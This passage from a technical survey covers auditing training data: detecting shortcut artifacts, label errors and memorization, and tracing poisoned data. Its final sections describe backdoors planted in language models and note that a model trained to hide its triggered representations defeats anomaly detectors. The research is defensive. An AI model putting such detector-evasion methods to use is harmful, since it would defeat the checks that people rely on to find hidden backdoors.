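Once an auditor suspects a specific artifact, she can test it without any attribution method. The researchers did this for the IMDB reviews by editing the ratings. Deleting the rating changed 9% of predictions. Replacing a rating $r$ with $10-r$ changed 34%, and giving every positive review a 1 and every negative review a 10 changed 38%.

Deleting ratings probably understates how much the model relies on them, because the rest of the review usually supports the same prediction. Occlusion in images has the same problem when two cues are redundant. Replacing the rating with one that contradicts the text is a stronger test, because the number and the text then support different predictions.

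In the tweets, replacing a random word with a mask token changed 1.8% of predictions on average. Masking "you" changed 13.6%, "@" 10.5%, "!" 7.6% and "white" 33.3%. The effect of the punctuation is good evidence of an artifact, since an "@" has no bearing on whether a tweet is hateful. The result for "white" is harder to interpret, because the word is half of a common insult and masking it can change what the tweet means.

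Rephrasing BoolQ questions of the form "Is X the same as Y?" showed that the model didn't reliably handle their meaning. Rewording them as "Is X and Y the same?" should never change the answer, but it changed 10% of the model's answers. Rewording them as "Is X different from Y?" should always reverse the answer, but it did so only 23% of the time. Whether this counts as an artifact is debatable, since the form of the question wasn't correlated with a particular answer in the data.

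Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate both the search and the edits:

1. A language model reads batches of unlabelled training examples and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that go with a label in one part of the data and again in another.
3. A screening test looks at examples where the pattern is present but its usual label is wrong, and checks whether the classifier predicts that label unusually often.
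4. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning, and a second language model checks the rewrite. The pattern counts as a shortcut if the classifier's probability for the associated label falls significantly.

Because the patterns are code, they can describe a relation such as overlap as easily as the presence of a word. Of ten patterns from MNLI, the edits confirmed nine for BERT and six for the related model RoBERTa, which did not use the cues for contradiction that BERT relied on. The two models had therefore learned different shortcuts from the same data. The edits confirmed none of the patterns in sentiment data.

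Of these methods, this comes closest to an open search, but two things weaken the evidence. Overlap and negation are well-known artifacts, so the language model that proposed the patterns was probably trained on text describing them. And when a text contained several patterns, the rewriting step removed them together by default, so the effect of one pattern could be attributed to another.

### Nine students look for the artifact

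The paper that introduced the hybrid tested whether people can use these explanations. Nine graduate students in machine learning and language processing were asked to find artifacts planted in IMDB reviews. The artifacts were neutral adjectives, common first names, or pronouns of one gender, and they correlated with the label in the training data but not in the test data.

Each student did three tasks, each with a different explanation method and a different type of artifact. In each task, they saw ten reviews that the model had misclassified, with explanations. They could also type in their own text and see the model's output.

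| Explanation | Artifacts found | Queries to the model | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelatIF | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| RelatIF + gradient | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Most students gave up early when they had only influential examples. Reviews are long, and an unmarked list doesn't show which of several hundred words to compare. Students found nearly half of the artifacts with the hybrid.

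The gap between examples alone and the other two methods is large enough to take seriously, even with nine people, but the gap between saliency and the hybrid is less certain. The students who saw hybrid explanations also ran more experiments on the model, so some of the gain may come from extra testing. No group could query the model without any explanation. All the artifacts were single words, which suits highlighting, and the students knew they were looking for words that went with a label, so the study can't show how well people would find an artifact like word overlap.

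### The test set has to contain the artifact

The researchers say the biggest caveat to their approach is that it needs a good validation set. All 100 film reviews in their test contained a rating, and all the HANS queries had complete overlap. As with image shortcuts, queries that lack the artifact may not reveal it. The procedure therefore works best when the auditor already has inputs on which the model fails.

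Collections of such inputs exist for known artifacts. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) assembles six test sets for large language models. These include texts rewritten in a biblical style and 3,000 HANS pairs for each of three kinds of overlap. An auditor could use the model's failures on each set as queries. For an artifact that nobody has described, she might start with the model's errors on data from a new source, since those inputs are more likely to break whatever pattern the model learned.

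### Text generators used as classifiers

BERT processes a whole text at once, while most current language models process text from left to right and produce a label as the next token, which offers another way to score words. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained the small model GPT-2 on film reviews in which one actor's name always appeared with praise and another's with criticism. Although the names appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews, inserting the name linked to criticism into positive reviews lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%.

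They traced the effect to a few attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from one token to another. These heads picked up the name and pushed the model towards a label before it had processed the whole review. Their method, head-based token attribution, first selects the heads $(l,h)$ whose output most changes the difference between the two labels' logits. It then gives token $i$ the score

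$$\sum_{(l,h)}A_i^{l,h}\;D\big(x_i^{\,l-1}W^{l,h}\big),$$

where $A_i^{l,h}$ is the attention that the head pays to the token, $x_i^{\,l-1}W^{l,h}$ is the information the head would copy from it, and $D$ converts that information into a difference between the labels' logits.

The new method and LIME both separated planted names from random ones better than integrated gradients did, and the new method left a wider gap between the two groups' scores. It runs the model once per text, while LIME runs it 3,000 times. Disabling the selected heads cut the average loss of accuracy from 30 percentage points to 6, which is good evidence that they carried the shortcut. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that when a model combines information from a whole sentence, it may store the result at a later token such as the full stop, which the method would then highlight. Artifacts that depend on comparing two sentences,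 such as overlap, seem especially likely to cause this.

On the example side, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether influence scores can trace a relation between words in models of the GPT-2 type. They trained models with and without the sentences that show a given grammatical pattern, such as the agreement between "boy" and "himself". They then scored training sentences by the difference

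$$\Delta I(z)=I(z,s^+)-I(z,s^-),$$

where $s^+$ is a correct sentence ("The boy hurt himself") and $s^-$ differs from it only in the pattern ("The boy hurt herself"). Across grammatical patterns and facts, the highly ranked examples were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the pattern or fact in question. An auditor who tallies a suspected artifact in the top examples can therefore miss some of its sources.

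The subtraction could also help with word overlap. An auditor could compare a HANS pair with a version in which synonyms replace the shared words. Influence from the topic should largely cancel, and the remainder should reflect the overlap, provided the model otherwise treats the synonyms like the words they replace.

Like the hybrid, newer methods mark words inside training texts. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) scores each training token by how much its log-probability differs between two updated copies of the model. In one example chosen for its style, the top tokens pointed to first-person narration, which is closer to an abstract artifact than to a single word. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) ranks whole documents by combining their highest token scores, which improved attribution. This should help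 when the relevant phrase is a small part of a long text, such as a rating in a film review.

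## Finding mislabelled and memorized examples

The searches for shortcuts and artifacts all began with a query. In a search for wrong labels, each training example can serve as its own query.

### Self-influence

Self-influence is the estimated effect of a training example on its own loss. An influence function gives it as $g_i^\top H^{-1}g_i$, and TracIn as $\sum_c\eta_c\lVert g_i(\theta_c)\rVert^2$, which requires only the length of the example's gradient at each checkpoint. For logistic regression, the influence-function version splits into two factors:

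$$g_i^\top H^{-1}g_i=(1-p_i)^2\;\,x_i^\top H^{-1}x_i ,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to the example's label. The first factor is large when the label contradicts what the model learned from the rest of the data, and the second is large when few other examples resemble the input. Suppose an ordinary image has a wrong label, with $p_i=0.05$ and a second factor of 1. It scores 0.90. A correctly labelled image of something rare, with $p_i=0.5$ and a second factor of 4, scores 1.00. In both cases the model can't infer the label from similar examples and has to memorize it, as *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) explains. The score alone therefore can't separate errors from rare cases. The same examples are often the outliers that top the lists for unrelated queries.

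Influence functions can also miss an example that the model has already fitted. In the toy model, removing the tagged horse, A, and retraining raises the squared error on A by 0.248, but the influence function predicts a rise of only 0.004. For B, the actual rise is 0.600 and the predicted rise is 0.216. The prediction for A is so low because A's gradient has almost vanished by the end of training. TracIn can still find such an example because it also uses earlier checkpoints.

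### The label-flip experiment

In the standard test, a researcher changes some of the training labels, trains a model on the altered data and ranks the training examples by self-influence. The score is the share of changed labels found after checking a given fraction of the ranking.

Koh and Liang ran the test on 4,147 emails with a logistic regression model that detected spam from word counts. They flipped a random 10% of the labels and repeated the experiment 40 times. Checking emails in order of self-influence found the flipped labels faster than checking them at random or in order of training loss.

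Yeh and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a task of classifying automobiles and horses, which left the model with a test accuracy of 0.55. They ranked images by the size of the representer weight $\alpha_i$ for the labelled class. This found as many flips as influence functions did, and correcting them gave a higher test accuracy. But that weight is proportional to $1-p_i$, so ranking by it is the same as ranking by loss, $-\log p_i$. In effect, influence functions and the loss of a regularized model found equally many flips.

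Garima and colleagues made the errors harder to spot by training a network on the correct CIFAR-10 labels, then changing 10% of the labels to the wrong class to which the network gave the highest probability. Checking the first 20% of each method's ranking uncovered more than 80% of the wrong labels with TracIn, but less than 50% with either influence functions or representer points.

The new network reached 99.6% accuracy on its altered training set, so it must have fitted at least 96% of the wrong labels. This probably put influence functions at a disadvantage, because they use only the final weights. The gap can be much smaller on easier data. In *f-INE* (2025), a new method performed about as well as TracIn and beat influence functions by only 3.8% on handwritten digits with 20% of the labels wrong.

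### The inspection effort saved

Of the 50,000 images in the CIFAR-10 training set, 5,000 had wrong labels. The table is based on the assumption that a person needs ten seconds to check an image.

| Order of checking | Images checked | Wrong labels found | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10,000 | About 1,000 | 28 |
| Influence functions or representer points | 10,000 | Fewer than 2,500 | 28 |
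| TracIn | 10,000 | More than 4,000 | 28 |
| Random | 40,000 | About 4,000 | 111 |

TracIn saves about 30,000 checks, or 83 hours, compared with finding 4,000 errors at random. Up to 6,000 of the 10,000 images checked have correct labels. The 40,000 unchecked images contain fewer than 1,000 errors, a rate below 2.5%, so continuing down the list would turn up errors much less often.

Real datasets usually have fewer errors. If only 1% of the labels were wrong and TracIn still placed 80% of the errors in the first fifth of the ranking, the reviewer would find 400 errors in 10,000 checks. That is still about four times as many as random checking would find, but 24 of every 25 images checked would be correctly labelled.

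### Ranking by loss is hard to beat

In *Interpreting Deep Models through the Lens of Data*, Mercier, Siddiqui and colleagues (2020) flipped labels in three time-series datasets. The table shows the percentage of flipped labels found when 10% of the labels were wrong and a reviewer checked 10% of the data. They tried six versions of the influence ranking and two of the representer ranking, and the table gives the best of each.

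| Dataset | Training loss | Influence functions | Representer points | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic anomalies | 94% | 84% | 12% | 9% |
| Character trajectories | 88% | 81% | 38% | 9% |
| FordB | 71% | 46% | 9% | 11% |

Ranking by loss worked best each time, even though an auditor couldn't have known in advance which influence ranking would be best. The poor results for representer points may come from how the researchers computed them. If they refitted the last layer to reproduce the model's outputs, the weights would measure the refit's error rather than disagreement with the given labels.

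Ranking examples by loss failed to put the mislabelled ones first when the model hadn't learned the task. With half the anomaly labels flipped, one model had an accuracy of 17%. Checking the half of the data with the highest loss found 17% of the flips, while the best influence ranking found 83%. The loss still separated flipped labels from correct ones, since the low-loss half contained the other 83% of the flips, and an auditor would have found these by checking that half first.

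Koh and Liang's opposite result may depend on the model. In logistic regression the curvature is easy to compute, so the second factor of self-influence adds reliable information about unusual inputs, but in a deep network that factor is a rough estimate.

Like influence functions, training loss can miss a wrong label that the network has memorized, because the loss on that example is low. An auditor can avoid this by computing the loss with a model that wasn't trained on the example. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, fine-tuned a language model on one part of a dataset and ranked the examples in another part by their loss. This clearly outperformed more complex detectors. Adding confident learning, which Northcutt and colleagues used to search for errors in test sets, improved the results little or not at all. To check a whole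 training set, an auditor can split it into five parts and score each part with a model trained on the other four.

Another signal that takes little compute is a label that differs from those of the example's nearest neighbours, such as an image labelled "cat" among images labelled "dog". *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) calls this the strongest signal of a wrong label, but there seems to be no direct comparison with self-influence. Similarity helps find wrong labels only when it is combined with the labels themselves. When Li and colleagues gave wrong labels to 20% of CIFAR-10's training images, similarity scores that ignored the labels did little better than chance at finding those images.

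They also ranked training examples by how much each was estimated to harm predictions on 5,000 images with verified labels, rather than by self-influence. This could separate errors from useful rare cases, because a rare but correct example should do little harm to those predictions. With TracIn, 83% of the top tenth of the ranking had wrong labels when the scores measured the logit of the correct class, but only 54% when they measured the loss. Removing that tenth and retraining raised test accuracy by 3.2 and 1.1 percentage points respectively.

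### Planted errors are easier than real ones

Human labelling mistakes tend to involve ambiguous inputs, so their losses overlap more with those of correct examples than the losses of randomly flipped labels do. Chong and colleagues created more realistic errors by restoring labels that individual annotators had chosen but that were rejected for the finished dataset. Random flips in the training labels did little harm to the models' true accuracy, but it fell steadily as the number of human errors grew. Accuracy appeared to rise because the test labels contained the same kinds of mistakes.

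Self-influence finds some naturally occurring label errors. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) applied it to the original MNIST collection of handwritten digits. Of the 20 top-ranked images, 16 were wrongly labelled or ambiguous, including several 3s that looked like 8s. The distinction matters to an auditor because relabelling an ambiguous image might not improve anything.

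People who check flagged examples also make mistakes. When Chong and colleagues repeated Northcutt and colleagues' check of 1,000 flagged Amazon reviews, with stricter controls against careless workers, the number of confirmed label errors fell from 732 to 510. An auditor should mix some unflagged examples in with the flagged ones to see how often checkers mark those as mislabelled too.

### Measuring memorization

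Self-influence approximates memorization as Feldman and Zhang define it, the drop in the probability of a correct answer on a training example when that example is left out. They also measure this drop on test examples. If $S_1,\dots,S_t$ are random subsets of the training data and $h_k$ is the model trained on $S_k$, the estimated influence of training example $i$ on test example $j$ is

$$\Pr_k\big[h_k(x'_j)=y'_j\mid i\in S_k\big]-\Pr_k\big[h_k(x'_j)=y'_j\mid i\notin S_k\big].$$

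Using training example $i$ as the test example gives its memorization score. If 98% of the models trained on an image classify it correctly, but only 15% of the others do, the score is 0.98 − 0.15 = 0.83. Every model contributes to the estimate for every example, so a few thousand models are enough. With 2,000 models, each trained on 70% of the data, the error bound gives a typical error of at most about 0.05.

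An example's memorization score is the probability that a model predicts its label when trained on it, minus the same probability when trained without it. Networks usually fit nearly all their training data, so the first probability is close to 1 and the score is close to the error rate on that example among models trained without it. This helps explain why held-out loss works so well for finding wrong labels. It also means that held-out loss is no better than self-influence at separating label errors from rare cases.

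### Why memorizing rare cases can help

Suppose a training set contains one photograph of an unusual kind of bobsled. The model has no way to distinguish a rare variety from a mislabelled image. If it ignores every such example, it will fail on similar bobsleds in the test set. Memorizing a mislabelled image usually reduces test accuracy less, because few test images resemble it. Feldman's long-tail theory generalizes this argument. When rare varieties make up much of the data, a model needs to memorize isolated examples to be as accurate as possible, and some of those will be mislabelled.

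To test the theory, Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class. The training image had to have a memorization score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15, meaning that it raised the chance of a correct answer on the test image by at least that much. They found 35 pairs in MNIST, 1,015 in CIFAR-100 and 1,641 in ImageNet. The ImageNet pairs involved 1,462 test images, of which 1,298 were paired with only one training image. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or part of the same series of photographs. Most pairs had a lower influence and showed similar but separate scenes.

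They then removed the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, at most about 2% of the training set. Test accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of that loss came from the 888 test images in the pairs, where accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. Memorizing these training examples therefore helped almost only on the test images paired with them.

Part of the accuracy lost in these experiments may come from near-duplicates shared between the training and test sets. A model that recognizes a test image because it memorized another shot from the same series may not recognize a new example of the same rare variety.

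A similar but smaller effect appears in text. In *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, Zheng and Jiang (2022) ranked film-review sentences by self-influence and removed the top 30%. Accuracy fell by 1.44 percentage points, compared with 0.70 when they removed a random 30%.

Feldman and Zhang also tried keeping one trained network and retraining only its last layer on each subset. This was 720 times faster, but it found only 38 CIFAR-100 examples with a memorization score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. By the time an example reaches the last layer, the network already represents it like others of its class. An auditor who examines only the last layer of a finished model may therefore miss memorized examples. TracIn used only the last layer in the CIFAR-10 test and still did well, perhaps because it included checkpoints from before the network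 had learned the wrong labels.

### When a memorized case becomes a shortcut

Memorizing a rare case helps if new inputs that resemble it have the same label, but hurts if the resemblance is incidental, as when the toy model gives a positive horse score to a tag with no horse.

Koh and Liang produced a more realistic case with hospital records. They trained a logistic regression model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would be readmitted. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. They removed the records of 20 children who had not been readmitted, which left three readmissions among four children, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set.

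Inspecting the model's weights didn't reveal the cause, because 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one marking a patient as a child. But for one misclassified child, each of the four children in the training set was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. Koh and Liang then calculated how much each feature of those four records contributed to this influence, and the "child" feature contributed most. This was an early use of training-feature attribution.

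An auditor can look for such cases by listing the test inputs that each memorized example affects, including those where it makes the model's predictions worse. Feldman and Zhang's pairs include only improvements within a class, so they can't reveal this kind of harm, but the same trained models could be used to find it. There is little direct research on how memorization turns into a shortcut, though *SoK* (2023), a review of machine-learning defences and risks, associates reliance on spurious attributes with more memorization.

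### What feature attribution adds

Ordinary heatmaps seem poor at exposing wrong labels. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs with 10% of the training labels flipped. Heatmaps of the mislabelled images looked much like those from a network trained with the correct labels, probably because a network can use the same outline of a bird to produce either label. People who saw the heatmaps rejected the faulty model, but mostly because they noticed the wrong prediction.

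Attribution is more useful when it explains the memorization score instead of the prediction. Zheng and Jiang compare a training text $x$ with a version $x'$ in which a mask token replaces every word:

$$-\,s^\top\big[\nabla_\theta L(x,y)-\nabla_\theta L(x',y)\big],\qquad s=H^{-1}\nabla_\theta P(y\mid x).$$

They then divide this difference among the words in the same way as integrated gradients. The highest-scoring words tended to contradict the label, such as "tremendous promise" in a negative review. In photographs, the method marked the belly of a cat that looked like a frog. An auditor could use such maps to see why an example was hard to learn. Most of the object should contradict the label in a mislabelled image, while a rare but correctly labelled one should still have some parts that support it, such as the ordinary head of a dog whose body resembled a horse's.

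Zheng and Jiang tested the method by masking the top-scoring words in the most memorized texts, which reduced self-influence much more than masking random words did. This tests attribution directly on memorized inputs, but they used the same influence function to choose the words and measure the result, and they didn't retrain the model on the masked texts. They also found the attribution maps hard to interpret for natural language inference.

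### Tracing text word for word

A language model can memorize whole passages, and retraining it on thousands of subsets is impractical. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, search for the passages directly. Their system covers the complete training data of the open OLMo models, which for the largest is 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. It works as follows:

1. Find every longest stretch of the model's response that appears word for word in the training data, without crossing the end of a sentence.
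2. Keep the stretches least likely to occur by chance, judged by multiplying the frequencies of their tokens. A 458-token response keeps at most 23.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. Merge overlapping results and rank the documents by how well their words match the prompt and the response.

The search is fast because it uses a suffix array, an index that sorts every position in the training data by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. From a given point in the response, the system looks up where the remaining text would fall in that order. One of the two neighbouring entries must share the longest opening with that text, so a single lookup finds the longest match. Tracing a response takes about 4.5 seconds.

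In one example, a model answered a competition problem correctly, and the system found a calculation from that answer in the training data. The match is useful evidence that the step wasn't new, but Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the output. A common phrase may match thousands of documents, so a match alone doesn't establish memorization in Feldman and Zhang's sense.

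The search also misses anything the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks a match into shorter pieces, which many other programs also contain. OLMoTrace did well on seven-token excerpts, but on excerpts longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranks.

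Even exact matches may lie outside the part of a response that an auditor cares about. When *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced answers to moral questions from an OLMo model, 86% of the matching tokens were in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1% were in the decision. Decisions are short, so a small share is expected, but it leaves the auditor little evidence about where the judgment came from.

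## Tracing poisoned training data

Poisoned examples are harder to spot than randomly mislabelled ones because they follow a consistent pattern. A randomly mislabelled image stands out because it conflicts with the rest of the training set, but if 100 training images share a small mark and the same wrong label, the model can learn to predict that label from the mark. By the end of training it fits all 100 with almost no loss, so a ranking by loss or self-influence may put them near the bottom.

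An auditor may have to screen a dataset without a query, before anyone has seen a model misbehave. Or she may already have a bad output and want to trace it to the examples that caused it.

### Screening by internal representations

Many screening methods train a model on the suspect data and look at how it represents the training examples. Activation clustering does this for one class at a time:

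1. Record the last hidden layer's output for every training example with a given label.
2. Compress these outputs to a few dimensions.
3. Split them into two clusters.
4. Compare the clusters. A small, well-separated cluster is suspicious, while two of similar size suggest ordinary variation.

The idea is that the model labels a clean image "bird" because of the bird's features and a poisoned image "bird" because of the trigger, so it should represent the two images differently.

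Spectral signatures look for a single direction instead of two clusters. For each class, the method subtracts the mean representation $\bar h$, finds the direction $v$ in which the representations vary most, and gives each example the score

$$\big((h_i-\bar h)\cdot v\big)^2 .$$

The auditor then removes the examples with the highest scores. This works if the poisoned examples cause most of the variation. If they make up a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the class and their average representation differs from the clean average by $\Delta$, they add $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ to the variance in the direction of $\Delta$. Suppose $\Delta$ has length 10 and the clean examples have a variance of 1 in every direction. Poisoning 5% of the class then adds 4.75, which is easy to detect, but poisoning 0.1% adds about 0.1, which chance variation could hide.

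Deep k-NN removes a training example if its nearest neighbours mostly have a different label. It can fail when the poisons form a tight cluster. With 50 poisons close together, the 20 nearest neighbours of each may all be other poisons with the same label, so the method keeps them. With 150 neighbours, at most 49 are poisons, so clean examples with a different label can form the majority. The auditor therefore has to guess the size of the attack to choose $k$.

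Activation clustering and spectral signatures assume that poisons separate from clean examples of the same class. Harmless subgroups, such as horses photographed with riders, can separate too, so a cluster is only a reason to look more closely. Poisons may also fail to separate. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tested four detectors that flag language model inputs with unusual representations. On Gemma 2 2B, all four had an AUC above 0.94 for a simple trigger phrase once the model had learned it well. When the trigger was a fact that the model had to infer from a user's biography, the best detector had an AUC of 0.761 and the other three were below 0.6.

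In another test, the model was trained with a penalty for representing clean and triggered inputs differently, and the detectors' scores then ranged from 0.365 to 0.910. Someone who can only contribute data can't add such a penalty directly, so this result matters most to an auditor who received a finished model from a party she doesn't trust.

### Screening by words

Feature attribution can also screen a text dataset if the auditor averages its scores over many training examples. Afane, Satyam and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, start by training a temporary classifier on a balanced sample of the suspect data. For each word $w$ in the examples labelled with the class $c$ that the attacker is promoting, they compute

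$$\bar S(w)=\frac1{|T_w|}\sum_{x\in T_w}\big[f_c(x)-f_c(x\setminus w)\big],$$

where $T_w$ is the set of those examples that contain the word, $f_c$ is the logit of class $c$, and $x\setminus w$ is the text without the word. They treat words above a chosen percentile as possible triggers, remove the examples of class $c$ that contain them, and train the final model on the rest. The procedure added 19% to 32% to the training time.

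Averaging should help because a trigger supports a class almost every time it appears, while an ordinary word does so only in some sentences. The table shows how often attacks succeeded with and without SCOUT when 5% to 10% of the training data was poisoned. The first four rows cover two small language models on three standard datasets, and the last row covers three small models on two medical datasets.

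| Trigger | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, SCOUT |
|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 91–100% | 3–24% |
| An inserted sentence | 89–100% | 0–27% |
| A sentence structure | 55–99% | 9–56% |
| A writing style | 96–99% | 42–67% |
| A word that suits the topic | 69–100% | 25–44% |

This is probably the best case for using feature attribution against poisoning. The defence requires no triggered query and can find a trigger that reads naturally, which defences based on odd wording tend to miss. But it scores one word at a time, so it does worst when the trigger is a writing style, where no single word is responsible. Other defences beat it in several individual comparisons.

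SCOUT also requires the auditor to know which class the attacker is promoting, or else to repeat the scoring for every class. Because the cutoff is a percentile, the method flags words even in a clean dataset. In film reviews, some of the flagged words will be ordinary words of praise, so someone should read the list before deleting anything.

### Tracing a bad prediction

When poisoned training examples cause a bad prediction, an influence method should rank those examples first. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) shows that the usual methods often fail to do so. Hammoudeh and Lowd trained networks on 10,000 photographs of frogs and aeroplanes plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled "aeroplane". Every network trained with the zeros classified every new zero as an aeroplane, while networks trained without them were close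 to chance, so the 150 images were clearly responsible.

Even so, none of the three methods (TracIn, influence functions and representer points) consistently ranked the handwritten zeros among the five most influential images. The model learned the zeros so easily that their loss was often several orders of magnitude lower than that of the photographs. All three methods give low scores to examples the model fits well, as with the tagged horse in the toy model. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the low-loss penalty.

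Their remedy is to divide every gradient by its length. Applied to TracIn, this gives gradient aggregated similarity (GAS), a sum of cosines over the checkpoints:

$$\text{GAS}(z_i,z_t)=\sum_c\eta_c\,\frac{g_i(\theta_c)\cdot g_t(\theta_c)}{\lVert g_i(\theta_c)\rVert\,\lVert g_t(\theta_c)\rVert}.$$

Dividing by the length of the query's gradient also keeps the few checkpoints where that gradient is long from dominating the sum. A variant normalizes each layer separately. In one image network, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the weights but accounted for more than half of the gradient's length, so without this step they could outweigh the other layers.

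The table shows how well each method ranked the poisoned examples, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the fraction of the data that is poisoned. Ranges show how scores varied across classes, triggers or target sentences.

| Attack | GAS | TracIn | Influence functions | Representer points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in speech recognition | 0.88–1.00 | 0.30–0.90 | 0.35–0.85 | 0.05–0.14 |
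| Backdoor in image classification | 0.74–1.00 | 0.26–0.81 | 0.04–0.17 | 0.02–0.03 |
| Poisoned film reviews | 0.99–1.00 | 0.01–0.63 | Below 0.01 | Below 0.01 |
| Poisoned images, birds classified as dogs | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

The result for film reviews is the most impressive, because only 50 of more than 67,000 examples were poisoned. On the poisoned images in the last row, deep k-NN scored 0.08, although it was designed for that attack.

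To repair a model, Hammoudeh and Lowd remove the training examples with unusually high scores, retrain, and repeat until the bad prediction changes. With GAS, this removed 98.4% of the poisons in the speech data, 87.6% in the image backdoors, 99.6% in the film reviews and 65.1% in the poisoned images. It removed at most 0.5% of the clean data on average, and test accuracy hardly changed.

The procedure runs until the attack's success on the chosen query falls to zero, so the results on other triggered inputs are better evidence of whether the repair works. On those inputs, a repair based on a single query reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 4.7% for the speech backdoor and from 90.5% to 11.9% for the image backdoors.

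An attacker who knows about GAS can try to make the poisons look uninfluential. When Hammoudeh and Lowd simulated this on the poisoned images, the ranking score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. They expect GAS to work less well when there are very few poisons, when poisons make up so much of the data (such as 10%) that they no longer look unusual, or when an attack works without any example standing out.

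### Scores that change between training runs

A list of suspected training examples is less useful if a second training run would produce a different list. In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, K and Søgaard (2021) trained small networks on 1,000 handwritten digits with different random starting weights and data orders. For each query, they compared the tenth of the training examples that a method ranked as most influential in each of two runs. Two unrelated rankings would share about 10% of these examples. They also averaged each method's scores over 20 models and compared two such averages.

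| Method | Overlap between single models | Overlap between averages of 20 models |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the example and retraining | 17% | 26% |
| Influence functions | 29% | 29% |
| TracIn | 62% | 82% |
| Representer points | 68% | 93% |
| Gradient dot product | 58% | 87% |
| Gradient cosine | 62% | 89% |

Actual retraining was the least stable method, so K and Søgaard argue that it can't serve as the standard for judging the others. They also reject Hanawa and colleagues' class tests, since the most influential example can belong to another class. They propose poison detection instead. The tester plants a backdoor, uses triggered inputs as queries, and checks whether the method scores the poisoned training examples higher than the clean ones.

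All the averaged methods passed this test on the digits. On handwritten letters, TracIn passed, while influence functions, representer points and the gradient dot product failed. The paper's introduction lists gradient cosine as a failure, but its results section lists it as a success. Representer points were among the most stable methods and still failed, so agreement between runs doesn't show that a method is right.

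Poison detection is a good test of example-based explanations because the tester knows which examples are poisoned and their effect is large. Noise can hide the effect of one ordinary example, which probably explains much of the instability of retraining. But the test favours methods that find a group of similar examples with a strong joint effect, so a method could pass it and still explain ordinary predictions poorly. It also doesn't establish what the model would do without the examples.

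Averaging over training runs, as datamodels do, can hide a quirk of one run, but it is well suited to finding poisons. An attacker usually doesn't know the random seed, so the poisons have to work for most seeds and should score highly on average.

### Tracing backdoors in language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, fine-tuned three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 instruction examples. In 5% of the examples, the prompt began with a trigger and the response had an altered sentiment. Each model showed the planted behaviour on more than 99% of triggered prompts.

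Their method, representation gradient tracing, describes each example by two vectors from a single layer. One is the model's internal representation at the last token of the prompt, $H_{\text{last}}$. The other is the gradient of the loss with respect to the representation at the first token of the response, $g_{\text{first}}$. The score of a training example is the cosine between its joined vectors and the query's:

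$$\cos\big([H_{\text{last}},g_{\text{first}}]_i,\;[H_{\text{last}},g_{\text{first}}]_t\big).$$

The first vector summarizes the text the model has processed, and the second indicates how the representation would have to change to make the response more likely. The method uses the layer whose representations differ most from those of the layer before, or the last layer if none stands out.

The training data contained 250 poisoned examples, and more than 99% of the 250 top-ranked examples were poisoned. For the gradient-based methods, the figure was between 4% and 8%, compared with 5% for random selection. Li and colleagues say these methods did poorly because the magnitude of a weight gradient depends heavily on the length of the response, and because the clean and poisoned examples were very alike.

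Response length can't be the whole explanation. LESS, one of the baselines, uses cosine similarity, which ignores gradient magnitude, yet only 6% to 24% of its top ten results were correct for the backdoor, compared with at least 90% when the poisons were harmful requests with compliant answers. A more likely cause is that a weight gradient averages over the whole response, most of which looks normal in a poisoned example. Representation gradient tracing uses only the two positions where the trigger's effect should be clearest, and it did worse when it pooled all the tokens instead. It might also do worse on a backdoor whose effect appears late in a long response.

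The same gradients can score individual tokens in a retrieved example. In one test, Li and colleagues planted examples that gave the symbol for silver as "Na". When the fine-tuned model repeated the error, the highest-scoring token in the retrieved text was "Na". An auditor could then correct that token and keep the rest of the example.

In the backdoor test, every training example with the trigger was a poison, so a method that simply retrieved prompts with the trigger would have done just as well. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li and colleagues made the task harder by adding decoys. The trigger led to a wrong answer in one kind of context, and the decoys paired it with the right answer in other contexts. Plain representation similarity flagged 21% of the decoys, compared with 10% for random selection. The test didn't include representation gradient tracing, so it is unclear whether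 the gradient half of that method would have distinguished poisons from decoys.

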